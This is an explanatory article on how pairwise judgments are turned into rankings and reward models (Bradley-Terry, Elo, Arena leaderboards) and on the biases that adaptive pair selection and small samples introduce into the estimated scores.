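# Biases in adaptive pairwise comparison data used to learn human preferences

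## How do pairwise judgments become a ranking or a reward model?

Pairwise comparison measures qualities that have no natural unit, such as the merit of an essay or the helpfulness of an answer. A rater, who may be a person or an AI model (an AI judge), picks the better of two items, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each item. Schools grade writing this way, and chess federations rate players by a closely related method. AI developers use pairwise comparison to rank language models and to train reward models, which give a numerical score to any response, including ones nobody has judged. Often the data are adaptive, meaning that earlier results influence which pair comes next. This saves effort, but the choice of pairs can then affect the scores separately from the judgments themselves, as can other parts of the collection process.

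Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, is a convenient example. A user types a prompt, two anonymous language models answer side by side, and the user votes for one answer or declares a tie. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese technology site, carried Arena's text ranking for 23 to 29 November 2026. Some of its rows:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
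| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), new that week | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

If a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, as in chess, the leader's 15-point edge over third place means it would win about 52 of 100 votes against that model. First and tenth place are 26 points apart, so the leader would win about 54 of 100 votes against the tenth model. With margins this small, a modest distortion can reorder the list.

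Such a table depends on several decisions about how votes are collected. The operators decide which models are compared. According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models have a roughly equal chance of selection, subject to adjustments. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that described the platform, presented algorithms that choose pairs so that the ranking stabilizes sooner. A model that often faces weak opponents wins more easily, so the analysis has to account for the strength of its opponents. When a model enters also matters. Gemini 4 Neon joined the list with a fifteenth as many votes as Claude Opus 4.6, and because Arena retires older models, newer and older models have seldom faced the same opponents.

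Display order and who votes can also affect a ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles it inserts into ordinary chat sessions, found that these votes favored the answer on the left, and added a correction. In September 2025 Arena started discarding votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, and in March 2026 it limited voting for its video rankings, which had once included onlookers, to the person who wrote the prompt.

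### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all of this work rests on one formula. Give each item $i$ a score $s_i$ (some papers call it the log-strength). In the Bradley-Terry model the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

Equivalently, the log-odds of a win, $\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$, equal the difference $s_i - s_j$. A difference of 0 gives item $i$ a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%.

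*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, the rater perceives each item's quality with a normally distributed error and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. This replaces the logistic curve with a normal one and usually yields very similar scores.

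To fit the model, suppose items $i$ and $j$ meet $m_{ij}$ times and $i$ wins $c_{ij}$ of those comparisons. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of the whole record, read as a function of the scores, is (up to a constant) the likelihood

$$L(s) = \prod_{i<j} p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}\,(1-p_{ij})^{\,m_{ij}-c_{ij}}.$$

Maximum-likelihood fitting looks for the scores that make $L$ as large as possible. Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to $s_i$. Each win of item $i$ over $j$ contributes $1-p_{ij}$ and each loss contributes $-p_{ij}$, so the slope is the item's total wins $w_i$ minus $\sum_j m_{ij}p_{ij}$. At the maximum the slope is zero:

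$$w_i = \sum_j m_{ij}\,p_{ij} \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

The right-hand side is item $i$'s expected number of wins under the model against the opponents it met. Fitting therefore means finding the scores at which every item's expected wins equal its observed wins. An item that wins twelve of twenty comparisons against strong opponents gets a higher score than one that wins twelve of twenty against weak opponents, so the scores account for differences in opponent strength.

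With only two items, the fit can be calculated by hand. If item A wins 15 of 20 comparisons with item B, the condition is $20\,p = 15$, where $p$ is the probability that A beats B. So $p = 0.75$, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the scores is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, or about 191 points on the chess rating scale.

If the schedule of comparisons is fixed, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each item's total wins. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results would leave the totals and the scores unchanged. Bradley-Terry is the only model of this general kind with that property. The fitted model also matches each item's expected wins to its observed wins, which is appealing because it would be odd to conclude from a team's results alone that it should have won more often than it did. Hamilton and colleagues mention this defence and add that it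 overlooks the bias that a finite number of comparisons can cause.

In practice the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. *VisionArena* (2024), a ranking of models that answer questions about images, codes each vote as a row with +1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for all others. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, duplicates every vote so that a tie can count once as a win for each model. The signs in each row record which answer came first, but the plain model has no term for the effect of display order, so any habit of favouring the first answer ends up in the scores or the noise.

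### What the data can pin down

Adding 100 to every score changes no win probability, so comparisons can fix only the differences between scores. The analyst has to choose the zero point, either by making the scores sum to zero or by assigning a value to one reference item. Arena pinned an older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) set the same model to 0 instead, which did not affect the ranking. The figure 1527 therefore cannot be interpreted by itself. In the same week, a version of Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1502 on Arena's text list and 1822 on its web development list, and IT之家 rightly warned readers against comparing the two.

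A similar problem arises within a single dataset if the comparison graph, whose points are items and whose links are the pairs that raters have compared, falls into separate pieces. Suppose raters compare essays from two schools, but only ever pair essays from the same school. Raising every score in one school by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data cannot show which school writes better. One link between the pieces removes the ambiguity, but the estimated gap between items that were never compared directly then depends on the model. If A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, B beats C in 15 of 20, and A is never compared with C, the fitted gap between A and C is $2\ln 3$. The two odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so the model predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time.

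Even a connected comparison graph does not guarantee usable scores. Suppose A wins all 20 comparisons with B. The likelihood is $p^{20}$, where $p$ is the modelled probability that A beats B. This is 0.38 when A's score is 3 above B's, 0.87 at a gap of 5 and 0.999 at a gap of 10. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it. Lester Ford gave the exact condition for finite, unique scores in 1957, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates it. For every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other.

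Undefeated items are common when each item gets few comparisons. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) studies school assessment, where the platform No More Marking asks for about 20 comparisons per piece of work. A piece with a 90% chance of beating each opponent wins all 20 about one time in eight. The usual remedy is to add a penalty term to the fitting procedure, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

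Comparisons also differ in how much they reveal. The information that one comparison carries about the gap between two scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first item wins. This is also the slope of the win probability as the gap changes: where the curve is steep, a small difference in quality shows up in the results, and where it is flat the stronger item wins almost regardless. Since

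$$p(1-p) = \tfrac14 - \left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2,$$

information peaks at $\tfrac14$ when the odds are even. It falls to 0.09 when the favourite wins 90% of the time and to about 0.01 at 99%.

Information adds up over comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons if the items are equally strong, about 280 if the stronger item wins 90% of the time, and about 2,500 if it wins 99% of the time. This is why it is attractive to pair items of similar strength. For the 15 wins in 20 above, the total information is $20 \times 0.1875 = 3.75$ and the standard error is about 0.52. An approximate 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from 0.09 to 2.11, which is barely enough to establish that A is better.

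### Updating after each result, or fitting everything at once

The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the same win probability but no joint fit. After each comparison it moves the two scores by equal and opposite amounts,

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + K\,(y - p_{ij}), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j - K\,(y - p_{ij}),$$

where $y$ is 1 if item $i$ won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie, and $K$ sets the size of the step. An expected win changes little and an upset changes a lot. The bracket is exactly what a single result adds to the slope of the log-likelihood, so Elo takes one small uphill step per comparison and then discards the result.

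The order of results therefore affects the final scores. If A and B start level with $K = 0.2$ and A wins the first comparison, A leads by 0.2. If B wins the second, B finishes ahead by about 0.02, because A was the slight favourite and so the second step is larger than the first. If the two results are swapped, A finishes ahead. A joint fit gives a gap of zero in either order.

In December 2023, LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models and switched from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit of all the votes. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported significantly more stable ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that Elo's running score never converges to a true value but adapts when the items or the raters change, whereas the joint Bradley-Terry fit converges when there is a fixed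 value to find and otherwise does not adapt. This is a reason to prefer Elo for a chess player who improves over the years and the joint fit for a language model with fixed weights.

Fitting a model to all the comparisons at once makes the result independent of the order in which they are recorded, but it cannot remove the influence of early results on which pairs were compared later.

### From a list of scores to a reward model

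On a leaderboard the items are whole language models, and each may collect tens of thousands of votes. In preference training the items are single responses, most of which appear in very few comparisons, and the developer wants scores for responses that do not exist yet. A separate score for each item is then of no use. The developer instead trains a function $r(x, y)$, in practice a neural network, that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. The Bradley-Terry formula stays as it was, with $r$ in place of $s$. For a prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

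$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

averaged over the dataset. This is the negative log-likelihood from before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer then trains a language model to produce responses that the function scores highly.

The reward model has the same oddities as the simple model. Adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the difference between two responses' rewards unchanged, so the loss does not directly make rewards comparable across prompts. If the function already orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss further, just as raising an undefeated item's score does in the simple model. Unlike the simple model, the reward model uses one set of parameters for all responses. If raters favour long answers in the pairs they see, the network can learn to reward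 length, and it will then do so for answers no rater has seen.

### Three kinds of error

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, accepts that Bradley-Terry is a sounder basis for ranking than Elo but notes that its effectiveness depends on several assumptions. Collecting more votes corrects only some kinds of error in the scores.

Random error is the chance variation in scores that would appear if the same collection were repeated with new votes. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, which is why Arena's margin is ±10 for a model with 4,255 votes and ±3 for one with 84,109. These margins measure only random error.

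Estimator bias is the difference between an estimate's average over many repeated collections and the true value. Hamilton and Tawn measure it by simulation: they fix the true scores of 100 items, generate 1,000 artificial assessments and average the estimates for each item. Bias appears even with two items. If A's true chance of beating B is 75%, the true gap between their scores is 1.10, and A should win 15 of 20 comparisons on average. If A wins 16, the estimated gap is 1.39, which is 0.29 too high. If A wins 14, it is 0.85, which is only 0.25 too low. This asymmetry raises the average estimate to about 1.17, excluding the rare runs in which A wins all 20. With 200 comparisons, the excess drops below 0.01.

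That calculation takes the list of pairs as given. As Fang and colleagues observe, the standard assumption of independent outcomes implies that the choice of pairs is unrelated to the items' strengths, but adaptive pair selection deliberately links the two.

Even with unlimited data, a model can converge to different scores depending on which pairs are compared and how often. This happens when the model is misspecified, meaning that no choice of scores reproduces the real preferences. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, each with its own true win probability, but the model has only 99 free score differences to describe them. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. The model then requires A to beat C 90% of the time, but suppose the true rate is 80%. The fitted score gap between A and C is 2.20 with unlimited data on only the first two pairs, and 1.72 with unlimited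 data split equally among all three.

Real votes depart from the Bradley-Terry model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts, although correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. A preference for the left-hand answer can also change what the ranking measures, as can a pool of voters whose tastes differ from those of the people the ranking is meant to serve.

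Calling scores "unbiased" can obscure these distinctions. Arena states that its scores remain unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses, because the fit gives less weight to pairs that appear often. If the statistical model is misspecified, this reweighting changes the compromise it fits to the data. Reweighting alone does not correct estimator bias in the scores of models with few votes, and it increases random error, as Arena acknowledged when it introduced the current scheme in July 2025.

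## Why are pairs chosen adaptively, and what does theory guarantee?

A school can rarely pay teachers to judge every possible pair of essays. Adaptive pair selection tries to choose pairs whose results are uncertain, because the information from comparing them, $p(1-p)$, is high.

How much adaptive pairing can help depends on how widely the items' true scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, comparing a random pair yields 0.18 units of information on average, compared with 0.25 for an even match, so perfect matching would gather information about 1.4 times as fast. With a standard deviation of 3, a random pair yields only 0.09 on average, and perfect matching would be nearly three times as fast. Real selection rules don't reach these figures, because they must estimate which items are similar from the same comparisons.

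### Rules for choosing the next pair

The Swiss system, which comes from chess tournaments, chooses pairs using only each item's number of wins. The first round is random, and after that each item is compared with another that has the same number of wins. Among 564 essays, about 70 will have won all three comparisons after three rounds, 210 will have won two, 210 one and 70 none. This sorts the essays only roughly, but it prevents most comparisons between a very good essay and a very poor one.

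Alastair Pollitt's adaptive comparative judgement starts with Swiss rounds and then uses a fitted model to choose pairs. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, describe a trial with 564 geography essays and 23 raters. After three Swiss rounds, the software estimated a score for each essay and began to pair essays whose estimated scores were within a maximum distance of each other. It also reused the second essay in one pair as the first essay in the next, so the rater had only one new essay to read. Each rater made 150 judgments, for a total of 3,450, or about 12 per essay. These covered at most 2.2% of the 158,766 possible pairs.

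According to Hamilton and Tawn, Pollitt claimed that his method matches the reliability of random pairing with fewer judgments. The reported reliability in the geography trial was 0.97. However, Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive selection can inflate the reliability statistic, so a high value does not establish that the method needs fewer judgments. Simulations that check the ranking against a known true order are better evidence.

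A progressive rule delays the search for close matches until there is some evidence to base it on. Javier Revuelta and Vicente Ponsoda proposed it in 1998 for computerised tests, and Hamilton and Tawn list their work among the adaptive schemes for pairwise comparison. Each candidate pair gets a priority

$$(1-w)\,R + w\,p(1-p),$$

where $R$ is a random number between 0 and 0.25, $p$ is the estimated win probability, and the weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as the session proceeds. At the start the choice is pure chance. Halfway through, a pair in which the favourite wins 90% of the time still outranks a given even match about 6% of the time, and by the end it never does. The early randomness matters because the first estimates of $p$ rest on a few results and may be badly wrong.

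Bayesian rules begin with a probability distribution over the scores and update it after each result. The starting distribution can include earlier knowledge about the items. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, Glickman and Jensen consider this particularly relevant to tournament schedules. For each candidate pair, the program calculates how likely each outcome is and how the distribution would change after it. The pair's expected gain is the average improvement over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

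This one-step calculation, known as the knowledge gradient, can define improvement in different ways. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, tested three versions. One favours pairs likely to change the rank order, another favours pairs likely to reduce uncertainty about the ranks, and the third favours pairs likely to separate the scores relative to their uncertainty. With 20 items, an exact calculation would take 380 simulation runs before every comparison, two for each of the 190 pairs, so they replaced it with a fast approximation.

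They compared these rules with random pairing, a schedule that avoids repeated pairs, and a simpler entropy rule that picks the pair whose order is most uncertain. They simulated lists of 5 to 25 items, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and ran each set-up 50 times. At the noise level they consider closest to practice, the better of two items one standard deviation apart wins about 98% of the time. The entropy rule gave the most accurate rankings at this level and at all lower ones. At the highest noise level, where that rate is about 86%, the rule that separates the scores did better. The knowledge-gradient version of the entropy rule did worst at the middle level, so calculating a step ahead did not in itself give an advantage.

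Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, explain one way the one-step calculation goes wrong when choosing the best few items from a long list. A single yes-or-no result can change the estimates only by a limited amount, so once the leading group is moderately clear, no single comparison can change its membership. The knowledge gradient then assigns every comparison a value of zero, although the group may still be wrong. Their rule instead prioritises judgments that reduce uncertainty about items near the cutoff, and switches to the knowledge gradient for the last part of the budget.

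Their rule can also select a single item for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. In the simulations, a rating used 1 unit of the budget and was right 75% of the time, while a comparison of two random items used 2 or 3 units and was right 85% of the time. The budget was 4 units per item, so for 40 items it was enough for 160 ratings or, at 3 units each, 53 comparisons.

In a typical run, the rule mostly chose ratings during the first half of the budget, then gradually shifted to comparisons of items near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the chosen group's total quality fell short of the true best group's. Using only ratings made this shortfall 1.3 to 16 times as large as using both ratings and comparisons. Using only comparisons worked about as well as using both when each comparison took 2 units of the budget. When each took 3 units instead, the shortfall grew by 57% to 167%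 with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with both. A fixed schedule that used ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second did worse than the adaptive mixture in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%. The fixed schedule still used their rule to choose which items to judge, so this difference reflects only the benefit of choosing adaptively between ratings and comparisons.

A rule that chooses between ratings and pairwise comparisons by rewarding any reduction in uncertainty will collect too many ratings. This is because a rating also reduces uncertainty about how good the items are on average, which is irrelevant to choosing among them. Goldberger and Rudi say they made this mistake at first.

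In another test in the same paper, the raters were more accurate than the program assumed (85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons), and the shortfall was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than under correct assumptions. Several good items got repeated thumbs-up ratings, the estimates became overconfident, and the program moved on to comparisons before enough of the other items had been rated. Raters also often need their work in batches, which means choosing each batch before its results are known. In a second test, this raised the shortfall by 5% to 8% with 32 batches and by 31% to 145% with only four.

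These savings apply to a fixed list of items and do not carry over automatically to training a reward model.

### Elimination by confidence intervals

The rules so far come with little assurance that the final order is right. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and When Parametric Assumptions Do Not Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2019) prove such a guarantee for an algorithm that adapts differently, choosing which items still need comparisons but picking their opponents at random.

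The algorithm ranks items by their average win rate. If $M_{ij}$ is the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, the average win rate of item $i$ among $n$ items is

$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij},$$

its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Suppose the aim is to find the top $k$ items. In each round, every undecided item meets an opponent drawn at random from all the other items, including those already settled. The algorithm updates the item's observed win rate and puts a band around it. Once an item's win rate is far enough above or below the boundary between the $k$-th and the next item, the algorithm assigns it to the top group or the rest and stops testing it. With more boundaries, the same procedure yields a complete ranking.

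The user sets a tolerated failure probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns exactly the right groups with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof requires that each pair has a fixed win probability, that outcomes are independent, and that no two items tie exactly at a boundary. It does not require the Bradley-Terry model, and it allows cyclic preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

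If the items are numbered from best to worst, the required number of comparisons is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{1}{(\tau_i-\tau_{k+1})^2}+\sum_{i>k}\frac{1}{(\tau_k-\tau_i)^2}.$$

The number of comparisons each item needs depends on its own distance from the boundary. Random pairing without elimination needs about $n/(\tau_k-\tau_{k+1})^2$, again up to a logarithm, because it tests every item as thoroughly as the hardest one. If ten items have average win rates 0.05 apart and the goal is to find the best, the sum is about 1,000 and the figure for random pairing is 4,000. The difference comes from the weak items. The last item is nine times as far from the top as the runner-up, so ruling it out takes one eighty-first as many comparisons.

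The advantage of adaptive selection can grow in proportion to the number of items. It vanishes if the items form two groups with identical win rates inside each group, since every item is then equally hard to place. For a survey in which people chose between environmental proposals for New York City, Heckel and colleagues calculated that finding the top ten would take about 30 times as many comparisons without adaptive selection. They projected this figure from estimated win rates, leaving out logarithmic factors, and nobody tested it by running the survey both with and without adaptive selection.

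The confidence bands remain valid under adaptive selection because an item's opponents are always drawn at random from the whole list, whatever has happened before. Each new result therefore has the same probability $\tau_i$ of being a win. A Swiss tournament lacks this property because it gives successful items harder opponents, which pulls win rates towards one half.

The other reason concerns when the algorithm stops. An ordinary 95% interval is valid at a sample size fixed in advance. If the algorithm checked such an interval after every comparison, it would have many chances to stop when the interval missed the true win rate. Heckel and colleagues use wider bands that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, contain the true win rates of all items at all times simultaneously. As long as the bands hold, the algorithm's assignments are correct whenever it stops.

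This protection requires many judgments. With ten items, $\delta = 0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, the band is ±0.066, about twice the usual 95% margin of ±0.031. The algorithm also settles an item only when its lead reaches four times the band's half-width, or 0.26. Experiments by Heckel and colleagues indicate that narrower bands would be enough. Even so, Goldberger and Rudi believe such algorithms need far more judgments than the few per item that their setting allows.

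Heckel and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do much better than one that picks opponents at random and retires items early, not even an algorithm that assumes the Bradley-Terry model holds. The result applies when all win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Their basic lower bound covers problems in which every probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8. In that range, a comparison provides at least 0.234 units of information and a perfectly even match provides 0.25, which is at most 7% more. Matching items of similar strength therefore helps little, and nearly all the saving comes from retiring items early.

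The choice of opponents matters a great deal when outcomes are almost certain. If outcomes are fully certain, ranking becomes ordinary sorting, and a sorting method can find the best item with a number of comparisons proportional to $n\log n$, while the elimination algorithm may need $n^2\log n$. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms that rely on Bradley-Terry-like structure needed fewer comparisons than elimination when the outcomes of the most lopsided pairs were nearly certain, and more when they were not. When Heckel and colleagues replaced some of the Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers, the elimination algorithm still succeeded, but the other two often failed.

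### A correct order does not imply correct scores

This guarantee applies to the ranking of items by average win rate. Under Bradley-Terry, that ranking matches the ranking by score, but otherwise it can place an item above one that usually beats it. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.675, so the algorithm correctly ranks B first. An item's average win rate also depends on which other items are being compared, and removing C would put A first.

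A ranking can also be correct even if the distances between scores are inaccurate. In one simulation with ten items and 100 comparisons, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses, and the median share of pairs in the wrong order stayed at about 4%. The scores must have been less robust, because replacing 30% of outcomes with coin tosses reduces a 90% chance of winning to 78%, which shrinks the gap in log-odds from 2.20 to 1.27. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that coin tosses might replace some costly human judgments, but a coin toss carries no information about the items, so collecting fewer judgments would be simpler.

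The Bayesian score estimates provably converge to the true scores if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and every pair keeps receiving at least some fixed share of the comparisons, even though earlier results determine later pairs. Always choosing the pair rated most informative may leave some pairs without that share. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule covered only 49% of the 105 pairs.

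Choosing a random pair 20% of the time restores the guarantee, because every pair then keeps coming up. In the simulation, this raised coverage only to 72%, since about 90 random draws cannot reach all 105 pairs. It did not make the rankings more accurate. The theorem holds in the limit of unlimited data and does not bound the estimator's bias after 450 comparisons. An analyst who needs only a ranking can reasonably accept the missing pairs, but an examiner who converts scores into grades needs a stronger guarantee.

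### The cost of comparing only neighbours

Matching similar items has a cost that the information in a single comparison does not reveal. Suppose ten items are equally good, and raters compare each item only with the next one in a chain. With 20 comparisons on each of the nine links, the information per link is $20\times 0.25=5$, and the variance of the estimated score difference across one link is $1/5=0.2$. The difference between the two ends is the sum of nine independent differences, so its variance is

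$$9\times 0.2=1.8.$$

If the same 180 comparisons are spread evenly over all 45 pairs, each pair gets four. The four direct comparisons of the two end items carry only 1 unit of information, but there are also eight indirect routes, each through a third item. Each route has a variance of $1+1=2$ and so contributes half a unit. The total is $1+8\times 0.5=5$ units, which gives a variance of 0.2. Every pair has this variance, which is the same as that of a single link in the chain. When the items are equal, the chain is therefore no more precise even for neighbours, and its standard error between the end items is three times as large.

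If neighboring items' true scores are instead one unit apart, each item beats the next 73% of the time. Most pairs of distant items then have nearly certain results, so comparing them wastes effort.

| Variance of the estimated score difference | Chain | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal items, two middle neighbours | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal items, two ends | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Scores one unit apart, two middle neighbours | 0.25 | 0.57 |
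| Scores one unit apart, two ends | 2.3 | 2.2 |

With widely spaced items, the chain more than halves the variance of the estimated difference between the middle neighbours and barely increases it between the ends. Close matching therefore helps when the list covers a wide range of quality, but it is risky when the items are similar in quality, as the leading models on Arena are.

All the variances in the table measure random error under a schedule fixed in advance, so they reflect neither adaptive choice nor estimator bias. They would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons.

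A schedule can include some comparisons between items far apart on the scale and still keep most of the benefit of close matches. The software specification *Bayesian BTL Adaptive Pairing Design* reserves part of each round for comparisons with a small, regularly updated set of reference items. These comparisons connect items across the whole scale, while the others refine the order among nearby items.

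## Does adaptive pair selection bias the estimated scores?

Adaptive pair selection usually spreads the estimated scores too far apart, with strong items too high on average and weak items too low. Yet fitting the model doesn't involve the rule that chose the pairs, so the same results give the same scores whichever rule produced them. Hamilton and Tawn show how both statements can be true.

### The selection rule drops out of the likelihood

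Let $D_r$ be the list of pairs that raters compare in round $r$ of an assessment, and $C_r$ the outcomes. The probability of the whole record builds up round by round:

$$P(\text{record};s)=\prod_{r} P(D_r\mid\text{earlier results})\;P(C_r\mid D_r;s).$$

A Swiss rule, or any other rule that works only from earlier results, has no access to the true scores. A high true score does make an item more likely to win early and so to meet other winners, but the probability of those early wins is already in the product. The factor for choosing the pairs therefore does not contain $s$. The factor for the outcomes is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives

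$$L(s)=\Big[\prod_r P(D_r\mid\text{earlier results})\Big]\times\prod_{i<j}p_{ij}^{\,c_{ij}}(1-p_{ij})^{\,m_{ij}-c_{ij}}.$$

Taking the logarithm turns the bracket into a constant, which doesn't affect the slope. As under a fixed schedule, the best scores are those at which each item's expected wins equal its observed wins.

This settles what an analyst should compute from one dataset. Estimator bias concerns the average over all the datasets that the collection could have produced, and the selection rule changes how often each of them occurs. For example, suppose raters compare two equally good items, A and B, until A wins once. If A loses twice and then wins, its estimated win rate is 1/3, as it would be if the plan had been three comparisons from the start. With a fixed number of comparisons the estimate averages 0.5, the true value. With the rule of stopping at A's first win it averages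 0.69, according to a formula in Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*

### Stretched results become more common

The effect of Swiss pairing is visible with just four items and two rounds. The items are equally good, so every outcome is a coin toss. We label them A, B, C and D so that A beats B and C beats D in the first round. Swiss pairing then has to match the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. Random pairing without repeats is equally likely to choose those pairs or A with D and B with C.

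Bradley-Terry has no finite score for an undefeated item, so this example uses a simpler fit. It chooses scores that make each winner's lead over the loser as close as possible to one point, as measured by total squared error.

| Fitted scores | Variance | Chance under Swiss pairing | Chance under random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.50 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.75, 0.25, −0.25, −0.75 | 0.31 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
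| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |

The true variance of the scores is zero, but the fitted variance averages 0.31 under random pairing and 0.41 under Swiss pairing, which is 30% more. Both methods therefore overestimate the spread of the scores. No individual item's score is biased here, because the items are interchangeable and each one's fitted score averages zero.

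When the items really differ, individual scores become biased too. Near even odds the Bradley-Terry curve is almost a straight line with slope ¼, so for an item with $w_i$ wins in $m$ comparisons the fitted score is roughly

$$\hat s_i \approx (\text{average fitted score of its opponents}) + 4\left(\frac{w_i}{m}-\frac12\right).$$

The true scores obey the same equation if the observed win rate is replaced by the rate to be expected against those opponents. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

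$$\text{error in } \hat s_i \approx (\text{average error in its opponents' scores}) + 4\times\text{luck},$$

where luck is the observed win rate minus the expected one. If every item gets the same fixed number of comparisons, luck averages zero under any selection rule that uses only earlier results. What remains is the error in the opponents' scores. Under random pairing the opponents are an ordinary sample of the items and their errors roughly cancel. Under Swiss pairing a strong item meets items that have won a lot so far, and some of them won a lot by luck. Their scores are too high on average, and the strong item's score rises with them. Weak items meet unlucky opponents, and their scores fall.

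Hamilton and Tawn make the same point with a single comparison. When two strong items are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong item gives the winner a very high estimated score. Over many repeated comparisons, each item's share of wins would approach the right value, but assessments usually have too few comparisons for that.

### Bias that exists without adaptive selection

Some bias would remain even if the pairs were fixed in advance. *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) showed that its direction depends on how the analyst handles extreme results. Theoretical work often assumes that all true scores lie between $-B$ and $B$ and restricts the fitted scores to the same range. For an item whose true score is $B$, this cuts off every overestimate but leaves the underestimates, so the item's average estimate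 is too low. Without the restriction, the average is too high, because lucky results raise the estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it. If the item has any chance of winning every comparison, the average is infinite.

Two items with true scores of 1 and −1 have a true gap of 2. After 20 comparisons, the fitted gap averages 1.78 if the analyst caps it at 2, and 2.20 if the cap is 4. With a cap of 2.5, it averages 1.98 because the two opposing biases almost cancel.

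The remedy, which Wang and colleagues call the stretched maximum-likelihood estimator, is to keep the restriction but make it looser than the true range. Their proofs assume $d$ items and $k$ comparisons of every pair, so each item has about $dk$ comparisons. If the restriction matches the true range exactly, the worst bias of any item shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{dk}$, the rate at which an item's random error shrinks. With a looser restriction, the worst bias shrinks like $1/(dk)$, apart from logarithms. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore at best halves the worst bias under the exact restriction, but cuts it to roughly a quarter under the looser one. The mean squared error still shrinks at the optimal rate under the looser restriction.

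In their simulations with ten items and true scores within ±1, the limit that minimised bias was always above 1, and it moved closer to 1 as the number of comparisons per pair grew. The looser limit also reduced bias when a random share of the pairs was missing. None of the simulations used adaptive pairing. The results support erring on the wide side when an analyst has to guess the range of the scores.

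### Swiss and random pairing in simulation

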